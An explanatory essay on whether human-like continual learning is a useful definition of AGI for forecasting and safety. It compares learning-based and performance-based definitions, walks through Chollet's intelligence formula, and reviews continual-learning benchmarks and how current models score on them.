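# Is human-like learning a useful definition of AGI for forecasting and safety?

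## What does it mean to define AGI by human-like learning?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Researchers disagree about how to define it more precisely, and a 2023 literature survey by Google DeepMind found several families of definition. The summary in IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists "ability to learn new tasks" and "economically valuable work" separately. Under a learning-based definition, whether a system is AGI depends on how it acquires knowledge and skill, with human learning as the standard, while under a performance-based definition it depends only on the tasks or jobs the system can do.

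People who define AGI by the range of tasks a system can do and people who define it by how the system learns can disagree about whether the same machine qualifies. Musser collected several researchers' views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026, when OpenAI was suggesting that AGI had arrived or was imminent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI came with the first large language models, because there was no fixed limit to what people could ask them to do. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has and would learn better.

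The learning-based view is older than chatbots. Peter Voss, an early AGI developer, listed the requirements of general intelligence in *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002). One requirement was a store of knowledge that the system adjusts "on an ongoing basis", relating each new item to what it already holds. Today's language models do not update their knowledge this way.

### How a language model learns, and when it stops

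A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more likely. After trillions of these predictions, the weights encode grammar, many facts and considerable skill at reasoning.

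Developers then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training favours whatever earned reward. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel writes that the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

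Developers normally freeze a model's weights when it goes on sale. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, gives several reasons. The most basic is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network only on new material overwrites what it learned before, because the same weights store both. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large models. If every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could also teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably wear away its original training in time. Updating is also slow and expensive. The article overstates the difficulty when it says developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. They can continue from the existing weights and mix in some of the older data. But they do this in large batches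 before a release, so the weights normally don't change from day to day while people are using the model.

The model can still pick things up in the meantime. Its context window holds everything it can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. If the window contains three invoices coded under a company's private scheme, the model may well code a fourth correctly, even though the scheme never appeared in its training. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. Several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens, which are the word fragments that models process. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 25 novels' worth. Products that seem to remember a user between conversations store notes in a separate database and retrieve them as needed.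 Researchers disagree about how far such notes can substitute for actual learning.

People who define AGI by human-like learning usually mean continual learning, which is acquiring new knowledge and skills from a stream of experience while keeping what one learned before. A computer scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better* named two questions as more important than avoiding forgetting and less often measured: how past learning makes future learning more efficient, and how later learning corrects earlier mistakes. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, gave Transformer a more demanding standard. He said a system that learns at the human level would have to collect its own training data from whatever it encountered, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the result without losing old memories. Nobody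 had demonstrated that when the article was published.

Sample efficiency, by contrast, is about how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel offers it as one definition of intelligence. By his rough estimate, a person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour will have encountered some 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, though at the lower end of his range it is about fifty thousandfold.

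The two ideas are worth separating because a machine could have one without the other. A model might learn from very few examples during training and then stop learning, while another might update continually but need ten thousand examples for each lesson. People do reasonably well at both.

### Three traits and one new employee

Learning-based definitions of AGI differ in detail, but much of what they require falls under three traits that people use in ordinary jobs: lifelong accumulation, real-time updating and social modelling.

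Suppose a hospital hires Maria to buy its supplies. In her first week she orders surgical gloves from an approved firm, and a nurse mentions that the firm's large size runs small. Maria changes the order that afternoon and never makes the mistake again. Real-time updating means learning this way, immediately and from a single remark. By her sixth month she has learned several hundred such lessons, few of them in any manual. She has begun to combine them, using what she remembers about past suppliers' problems to guess which new ones will cause trouble. Lifelong accumulation includes both these lessons and the earlier learning they build on, from school arithmetic to a previous warehouse job.

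Maria has also learned about the people she works with. She knows that the head of surgery marks every request urgent, while the pharmacist does so only when a ward is about to run out. When a colleague returns from leave unaware that a contract has lapsed, she tells him before he signs anything. This is called social modelling, which means representing what other people know, want and intend, and revising those beliefs through dealing with them.

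A language model in the same job might do much of the paperwork on its first day, and faster than Maria. After the nurse's remark, it would also get the next order right if the remark was still in its context window or in notes it consulted. But its weights would be the same after six months unless the developer had updated them.

AI researchers use this comparison themselves. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that one should think of an AI agent as "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

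Social modelling fits a little awkwardly with the other two traits, because they are ways of learning and it is something a learner knows about. The case for including it is that people learn a great deal from one another. The developmental psychologist Andrew Meltzoff says, in remarks reproduced by the Foresight Institute, that "humans learn best from other humans", and he attributes much of this to sensitive timing between the learner and a parent or tutor. Maria would have taken much longer to find out about the gloves if the nurse had not told her.

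### Definitions by performance

Forecasters mostly use performance-based definitions, and small differences of wording in these matter a good deal.

*High-level machine intelligence* is the usual term in surveys of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives a definition from an earlier survey, under which machines must be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A 2023 survey of AI researchers used a much more demanding definition, which the forecasting group AI Futures (2025) renders as "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task". A machine could meet the older definition years before the newer one, and neither definition includes any requirement about learning.

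AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines *top-human-expert-dominating AI*, or TED-AI, as an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", and also uses this as its definition of AGI. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, uses the term more narrowly, for a system that can outdo "the world's leading expert" in any field at reaching ambitious long-term goals, at a comparable cost and in a comparable time. She has in mind a single system better than Einstein at physics and better than Kissinger at statecraft.

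As Sarma and colleagues describe TED-AI, it covers learning indirectly, because its cognitive tasks include "meta-tasks" such as adapting to new situations and learning new skills. If picking up an unfamiliar job counts as a cognitive task, then a system that cannot do it as well as a top expert does not qualify as TED-AI, however much knowledge it already has.

How strict this is in practice depends on the test. AI Futures' concrete test for TED-AI is whether a system could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States if it were introduced today with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all the jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. A company could spend the three months collecting records from each kind of workplace, building practice tasks and retraining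 the model. A system that learned nothing by itself on the job might then pass, because engineers had given it the equivalent of its first six months of on-the-job learning in advance. It would still fail at work that kept changing too fast for this preparation.

The 95% figure is also used without its qualifications. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, Patel says his ultimate definition covers almost any job, perhaps 98% of them, but that for near-term debates he finds it more useful to ask whether AI "can automate 95% of white collar work", since robotics is slower. Comparing forecasts that use these different definitions requires interpreting some of them loosely. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) puts 15 forecasts on one chart under the definition "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality,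 speed, and cost than humans", and acknowledges that this is a bit of a stretch for some of the forecasters.

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, calls continual learning a huge bottleneck. He is among the best-known advocates of the view that learning is what AI lacks, but he defines AGI by performance and predicts that AI will not reach it without better learning. Someone else might hold that a system that does not learn as people do is not AGI, even if it does every office job in the country. If models with frozen weights automated those jobs, that would refute Patel's prediction but not the other position, which is a decision about how to use a word. If Patel is right, the two kinds of definition should point to roughly similar dates. If he is wrong, the dates could differ widely, and it would then matter which definition people had been using.

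### What a definition is for

People want at least three things from a definition of AGI. The first is a way to settle forecasts, which requires a criterion that two people who disagree can both check. Sarma and colleagues point out that "reaching AGI" does not resolve cleanly, so forecasting platforms have to write concrete conditions. Because these conditions are narrower than the general idea, they are easier to meet, and the platforms' dates are probably too early for AGI in any broader sense.

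A definition can also show progress towards AGI, but only if it allows for degrees. An OECD capability scale places continuous lifelong learning, without separate cycles to consolidate it, at its fifth level. Other researchers score models on tests adapted from human psychology.

When the definition is used for safety, a company or government tightens its precautions once a system meets it. The leading laboratories have mostly avoided using AGI as this trigger. Sarma and colleagues describe the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using specific dangerous capabilities instead, because a system could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology well before it was general. The definition of AGI can still affect policy. In RAND wargames in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

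A definition may suit one of these uses and not another. "Automates 95% of remote jobs" would work fairly well for settling a bet, but a government that waited until AI met that definition before planning for unemployment would be very late. Four questions help judge whether human-like learning, or a rival definition, is useful.

1. Can it be measured? Observers with different expectations should be able to run the same test and agree on the result, ideally with scores between nothing and full success.

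2. Does it track the consequences people care about? These include the loss of jobs, AI systems taking over the work of AI research, and people losing control of AI. A measure that rises while none of them comes any closer is of little help, and so is one that stays flat while they do.

3. Does it give warning early enough? The time available depends on how fast a new capability spreads, and history gives mixed guidance. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electrifying American factories lagged adoption by two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

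4. Can those consequences arrive without it? Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures thinks it quite plausible that much larger versions of current systems could automate all or almost all AI research without human-level continual learning. Frequent updates to the weights, large stores of files and lessons pooled from every deployed copy might make up for the lack. If he is right, anyone who waits for human-like learning as the signal to act could miss the event they were watching for.

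## Why take learning, not performance, as the mark of general intelligence?

People who put learning at the centre of general intelligence usually claim either that general intelligence consists in learning well, or that today's systems fall short of it, however it is defined, because they learn badly. Many writers shift from one claim to the other without acknowledging it.

### How developers can buy skill

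The fullest argument for the definition is François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which he wrote while he was a researcher at Google. The paper starts from the disappointing history of computer chess. In the early 1970s, many people thought a machine would need the whole range of human reasoning to play chess well, and the psychologist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the things chess involves. People do use these abilities to play chess, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and nobody could use its method for anything except similar board games.

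Chollet concludes that developers can produce skill at any task they know about in advance, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying training data. To show that skill gained from data is little evidence of intelligence, he imagines a program that is hardly more than a lookup table. It stores a huge number of situations from a video game with a good move for each, and in a new situation it plays the move stored for the most similar one. With enough examples it would play that game superbly, but adding more would never help it play a different game.

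He also gives the real example of OpenAI Five, a system that practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet thought the deep learning models of 2019 were a lot like the lookup table. That comparison fits today's language models poorly, since they can solve many problems that were new to both them and their developers. His argument about test scores has held up better. If a model passes a bar exam after training on tens of thousands of exam questions, the score doesn't show whether it could learn a different profession.

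### The formula, term by term

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks took it beyond that experience. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

*value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)*

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the range.

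*Value* is a weight for how much the task matters, which Chollet acknowledges is subjective. *Skill* is the level at which the task counts as solved. A system that reaches this level in only some of its training runs gets proportionally less credit.

The other three terms are all measured using the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job. *Priors* are the fraction of the shortest program for solving the task that could be derived from the system before training. *Experience* is the fraction that training supplied, counting only relevant information that the system had not yet absorbed. If a fast learner has absorbed everything relevant after ten lessons, the next ninety add nothing to its experience, whereas all hundred count for a learner that needed them all.

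*Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction of the solution still missing given the original system and the simplest program that got everything right in training. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on a new point at −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. A task earns credit in the formula when, as here, the simplest program that fits the training examples is not enough to handle new ones.

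Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. Both start with priors of 0.2, but the quick learner needs experience of 0.2 and the slow one needs 0.4. If we leave out the weights for value and skill, each system's score is the difficulty divided by the sum of its priors and experience. The quick learner scores 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and the slow one scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or 1.

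The same arithmetic gives low scores to systems that start out knowing a lot. Whatever a system knew at the start cannot also count as difficulty, so priors of 0.95 leave a difficulty of 0.05 at most. The score then cannot be much above 0.05, even if the system does the task perfectly. Chollet intends this, because he considers high skill and high intelligence different things, but it makes his measure an awkward definition of AGI. A machine that already knew medicine, law and engineering when it finished training would score close to zero on all three while doing the work of thousands of people. It might also be an excellent learner, but testing this would require tasks it did not already know, and these get harder to find as systems know more.

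Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offers it as a guide for test designers and says he does not claim to have the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept reduces to it.

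For simplicity, Chollet also has the system start each task with nothing carried over from the last one, though he says one could extend the formula to lifelong learning. As it stands, the formula measures sample efficiency but not continual learning. A system that forgot everything overnight could score very well, and Maria, the hospital buyer, would get no credit for combining six months of lessons about suppliers.

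### Is learning speed a single quantity?

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions of intelligence and finds learning efficiency attractive in some ways. People tend to call a child gifted for learning fast rather than for knowing many facts. But Chen also raises several objections to this definition, some stronger than others.

Chen objects that machines can already memorise hundreds of thousands of items quickly, so Chollet's definition would make them far more intelligent than people. But Chollet's formula gives no credit for pure memorising, because memorising involves no generalisation difficulty. Chen also takes the definition to assume unlimited data and computing power, when its purpose was to penalise systems for the data they use.

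Children are more of a problem for defining intelligence as learning. Chen cites research in which they learn better than adults, which would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. An adult will learn bookkeeping faster than a six-year-old, but much of that advantage comes from prior knowledge, which Chollet's formula divides by. In ordinary speech, "intelligent" refers to some of what a person has already learned as well as how fast they learn.

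Chen's best objection is that the shape of learning curves can make it unclear which of two learners is better. Suppose student A learns very quickly at first and slows down after mastering 90% of a subject, while student B starts slowly but is faster than A from that point on. Chollet's answer is to fix a level of skill in advance and compare how much experience each learner needs to reach it. But A may need less experience to reach 90%, and B less to reach 99%. Anyone who defines AGI by learning therefore has to set a performance threshold as well as say how fast the system must learn.

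### How human does the learning have to be?

Human learning is specialised, as Chollet argues. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. They solve two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can climb, swim and play basketball, even though human bodies didn't evolve to do these things, but would still die almost anywhere in the universe outside parts of Earth.

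Chollet concludes that "general" always means general over some chosen range of tasks, and that aiming for AGI in an absolute sense is a mistake. He recommends using human tasks because they are the only ones people can sensibly assess at present. That is a reasonable choice for a test, but it means the standard reflects what the testers care about. A machine that learned chemistry in an afternoon but never learned to read social cues could be powerful and still score poorly.

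In a debate on Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and calls human intelligence "a dubious benchmark for artificial systems". He argues that a mechanical engineer would not want to copy the human body, with all its fragility, and he sees no more reason to copy the mind. He would rather have the best possible driverless car, and does not care whether it could also babysit. A more familiar version of this objection is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

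How far the objection applies depends on what "human-like" means. Chollet's definition measures how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, whatever its mechanism, much as one might judge an aeroplane by whether it flies and how much fuel it burns. Also requiring weights that change from hour to hour, or a memory organised like a person's, is like requiring the aeroplane to flap its wings. Anyone who adds such a requirement has to show that no other arrangement gives the same results. Pinker's separate point about babysitting amounts to saying that generality is not worth having. Employers would probably disagree, since most jobs are a mixture of tasks.

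### Work that nobody trained for

Patel's argument of June 2025, by contrast, is a diagnosis based on his own use of the models. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated the models about five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they weren't improving, while his human editors kept getting better. He writes that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and less because of raw intelligence.

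Patel illustrates this with a saxophone lesson. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student got only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher would send her away and write down what went wrong, and the next student would read the notes and try to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No notes would be good enough to make this work. Patel thinks users of language models are in this teacher's position, because they can improve the instructions but always get a new student. He grants that models learn within a session. After he has rewritten a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model may make good suggestions for the next one, but by the following session it has lost what it learned.

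The saxophone is an extreme example, because playing technique is so hard to put into words. An editor could probably write down most of a podcast's house style. In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also doubted that human and AI learning were fundamentally different. He argued that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. Current models, he said, were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each adjustment, but were improving at both. He thought that a simple training loop, run by the AI itself, would probably have solved Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made one easy to use.

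Greenblatt also objected to Patel's wording because it contrasted intelligence with learning on the job, when people often count how fast someone learns on the job as part of intelligence. In that sentence, at least, Patel's view is very different from Chollet's, because he treats learning as something a worker needs in addition to intelligence.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) makes the case again with a better example. At a dinner, a biologist described spending her time looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do this. Patel does not dispute this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a training pipeline for one laboratory's dots, then another for its next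 small task, would take more effort than it saved. Human workers don't need a pipeline for each task, and Patel says every job involves a hundred such tasks a day, which change from one day to the next.

A developer might answer that teaching a model something once, for all its users, is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel agrees for common skills, such as using a web browser, but says that people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. The disagreement is partly about cost, which can change. If AI systems learned to build such pipelines for a few dollars each, the macrophages would no longer be an obstacle, even though no model had learned about them the way a technician does.

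In the same essay, Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who infers from the billions of dollars that developers spend on expert-written examples that their models "still lack the critical core of learning that an actual AGI must possess". Millidge is diagnosing what current models lack and also making learning part of the definition of AGI. Patel makes only the diagnosis. He expects that developers will have made significant progress on continual learning by 2030, and that he will still say then that they haven't reached AGI and that something else is missing.

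Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, responds to people who say that businesses are slow to adopt any new technology. In a passage that Patel quotes, he asks them how highly skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and says that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. This is a good reply to the idea that AGI would have to wait decades for companies to reorganise around it. It is less clear evidence about learning, because these immigrants arrive with years of training and experience. They fit in because they already have a great deal of general skill and can quickly learn how things work locally.

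Byrnes's own definition has the same mixture. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, AGI means hardware and software that can autonomously do "the kinds of stuff that ambitious human adults can do". His examples are founding and running companies, doing research, learning new skills, and operating an unfamiliar robot after very little practice. Including learning as one of the things the system must be able to do seems sensible, and it leaves open how the system learns. Byrnes thinks today's language models are nowhere near meeting this definition. A commenter on his short FAQ, *Artificial General Intelligence*, thought the difference was one of degree, and that longer context windows, better reasoning and a robot body would gradually close it.

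### A world too large to learn in advance

Patel says that training for everything beforehand would be uneconomic. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks it is impossible. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the "big world hypothesis" that he and his former student Javed hold. The hypothesis is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and the agent has to keep updating it. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

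The hypothesis is hard to deny, since prices change, colleagues leave, and training data can't include future events. But it shows only that something has to keep updating the approximation. A developer can do that by releasing a new version every few months and letting the model read current documents in between. A big world requires continuous learning in each agent only if these other methods are too slow or lose too much, which needs to be tested by experiment.

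A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* observed that Sutton and Patel talked past each other for much of their 2025 interview because Sutton's model of intelligence was the human infant, while Patel's was people doing science and engineering. Learning from experience looks like nearly all of intelligence in an infant, who can't read what others have written, but an engineer gets much of what she knows from books and other people.

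Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is often quoted in support of the same view. His diagnosis, in a November 2025 interview with Patel quoted in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he calls very fundamental. He later added that scaling up current methods would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

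Sutskever, however, uses "AGI" to mean a system that already knows how to do everything. He says in the interview that "a human being is not an AGI", because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He thinks this idea of AGI overshot the target, and in its place he describes a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little and is eager to learn. He therefore agrees with Chollet about what is worth building but keeps the performance-based definition of "AGI", so it is a mistake to cite him as saying that AGI requires human-like learning.

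*Real AGI*, a September 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, is the clearest attempt to include learning in the definition itself. "Real" stands for "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning", where learning means continuous learning from ongoing experience. The post argues that full generality already implies this kind of learning. People can think about any subject with some success, even one that is new to them, and a system can do that only if it can learn about things that were not in its training data.

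This is a better argument than pointing out that people learn continuously, because it derives the requirement from the word "general". But it leaves open how much learning is enough. The post counts at least four kinds of learning in humans: working memory, the gradual learning of facts and habits, memory for particular episodes, and learning from reward. It matches working memory with the context window and says that the language-model agents of 2024 had "one and a fraction" of the four. By that count, they were already learning continuously to a small degree, and whether they qualified as AGI would depend on where one drew the line. One commenter found the definition coherent but advised against calling it AGI, because that term already had too many competing definitions.

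## Can human-like learning be measured, and how do current systems score?

To say how much learning is enough for AGI, we need a way to measure it, and tests designed for people are a natural place to start. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to correlate in people. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

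| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

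Almost two thirds of the 30-point improvement came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. None came from long-term memory storage, the ability to take in and keep new information from recent experience.

To test storage, a tester shows the system new material, gives it the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experiences, and then asks about the material in a new session, with external tools such as web search switched off. Four of the ten points are for making associations, for example between cartoon aliens and their names, or between the name of a made-up cipher and the steps for using it. Three are for remembering the gist of a story, a film or a past conversation, and three are for recalling something exactly, such as a limerick or a phone number. Some of the tasks resemble what happens at work. For example, a user might mention that she now weighs 160 pounds, not 155, and ask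 a week later for her body mass index. The system passes if it uses the new weight without a reminder.

The two zeros are not very surprising, because a model with frozen weights cannot retain a limerick after the session ends unless the product stores notes for it. Whether such notes are allowed is a little unclear, since a tester could treat a product's built-in memory as part of the system or as an external tool. That choice could change the score by several points.

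Many developers work around the problem by putting everything relevant into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strong ability to compensate for a weak one. They class the context window as working memory, which people use to hold a phone number in mind while dialling. Using it for long-term storage, they argue, takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails for work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a long-term memory might instead be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

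These objections are mostly about cost and scale, so cheaper and longer context windows would weaken them. But every storage test takes place in a new session, which rules out relying on one long conversation, whatever it costs. An assistant that kept a year's correspondence open in a single session might remember every customer and still score zero on those tests. In this respect the framework is a learning-based definition, although most of its other tasks require only the right answer.

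Learning also has little weight in the total. Apart from storage, the main test of it is a card-sorting task worth 1%, in which the system has to infer a hidden rule from being told "right" or "wrong" and notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 failed that too. A system that failed both this task and all the storage tests could still score 89%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and nothing for storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores instead of just the total.

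GPT-5's score of 57% is now a historical figure, because OpenAI has released several generations of models since. The score also depends partly on judgement, because people grade the tasks the framework describes, and two graders could give the same system different totals.

### Scoring improvement

Remembering is only part of learning. Maria's employer cares more about whether the orders have improved since last month than about whether she can recite the old ones.

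*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures improvement directly. A system works through a sequence of related problems that share a hidden structure, which it can discover only by doing them. In one task, it answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews with deliberately unhelpful labels. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products, and a column called "vrf" records whether a review is verified. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of this budget it leaves unused. It should need far fewer queries once it has worked out the conventions. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

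The other five tasks involve software engineering, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker. Two or three experts reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience ought to help.

A high score could come from learning or from being good at databases to begin with. To separate these, Asawa and colleagues run each system both with its earlier experience available and starting afresh on every problem. The difference is the gain. Because the tasks use different scoring scales, they then divide the gain by the most that the system could have gained:

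*normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)*

Suppose we test two systems with a budget of ten queries and a maximum score of 1. Starting afresh, the strong system needs two queries per question and scores 0.80. With experience, it averages 1.8 queries and scores 0.82, a normalised gain of 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 10%. The weak system needs eight queries afresh and scores 0.20. With experience, it averages four and scores 0.60, a normalised gain of 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 50%. The strong system still scores higher, but it learned much less from experience.

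The division is fair to strong systems, which could otherwise show only small gains, but it also makes their scores less reliable. In this example, if the average number of queries with experience changed by 0.1, the strong system's gain would change by 5 percentage points and the weak one's by 1.25. Chollet's formula has a similar difficulty with systems that already know a lot. Asawa and colleagues address it by inventing conventions that a model could not have seen in training, so that even a knowledgeable one has something to learn.

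The highest gain was 25.4%, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window. The study tested models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026, which newer ones have since replaced. General ability did not predict gain very well. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, while the smaller and cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, a difference that variation between runs does not easily explain.

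Software designed to give models a better memory did not help much either. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, keeping the history gained 20.1% and cost about $18 per run. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with the same model and cost about $63. Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the relevant ones, gained 20.2%, about the same as keeping the history, though its final scores were somewhat lower. Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that the simple method beats dedicated memory systems therefore slightly overstates the result.

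The average also hides large differences between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but scored almost the same with and without experience in poker, software engineering and a task based on medical studies. Experts had confirmed that the medical task contained a pattern to learn, but none of the systems found it, and spurious correlations seem to have misled them. Across the benchmark, systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback.

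It is hard to say how far a gain of 25% is from human learning, because 100% on this scale is the best score a task allows, and a human expert might fall well short of it. The study also tested only systems that keep their experience as text, so it doesn't show how well a system that updated its weights would do.

### Keeping old lessons and replacing wrong ones

A good learner has to keep what is still useful (stability) and adapt when conditions change (plasticity). Asawa and colleagues measure stability by the gain on the first problem after a change in conditions, when only older lessons can help, and plasticity by the gain on the problems that follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so most of its gain came from seeing the same conditions repeatedly. It lost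 much of that gain when conditions changed.

Whether a test can detect any of this depends on the order of the tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences designed so that later tasks can reuse part of a solution, evidence or a way of working from earlier ones. It compares these with ordinary sequences, where the tasks may have nothing useful in common. According to *Agent Plasticity* (2026), the framework measures plasticity, generalisation and how stably agents reuse experience.

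The ordinary sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences showed clearer differences in plasticity. An agent may fail to improve over a string of unrelated tasks because there was nothing to learn. But Shu and colleagues also found that memory often helped little on ordinary sequences and on tasks held back from the agent's earlier experience, and sometimes made performance worse. People also misapply old lessons, but an employee whose experience regularly failed to help her outside the tasks she had practised would struggle at work.

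A learner may also have to deal with a new domain or with new facts in a familiar one. Maria might move to the pharmacy, where she would need to learn a new set of products without forgetting the old ones. Or a supplier might go bankrupt, and she would have to replace something she knew. Methods that help with one kind of change may be poor at the other. Distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the behaviour of another model or of another version of itself, accumulates knowledge steadily but struggles to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning from ongoing experience is better at replacing them, though noisy rewards can mislead it. Rewriting a model's instructions after each stage works quickly but tends to make it worse at later tasks. A single averaged score for continual learning would hide which kind of change a system can handle.

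### From exercises to jobs

More recent benchmarks are closer to paid work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 series of five assignments each, written by more than 50 industry experts and covering 89 professional roles. The assignments in a series differ, but knowledge from earlier ones helps with later ones. The best of 17 combinations of models and supporting software completed 47.67% of the levels.

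That figure mixes skill with learning, because a system that was already good at the work would complete many levels without learning anything. The gain from feedback is a better measure of learning. When systems received feedback on what was wrong and could resubmit their work, their completion rate rose by a median of only 5.3 percentage points. Even this gain measures correcting a piece of work more than applying a lesson to the next one.

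*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) uses longer sequences of tasks and better isolates the effect of experience. In each of five domains, an agent does 100 connected tasks of increasing difficulty, and after each one it can write or revise reusable instructions for itself. The researchers compare its results with those of an agent that does every task independently. Doing the tasks in sequence generally helped, but the benefit varied widely between models and domains.

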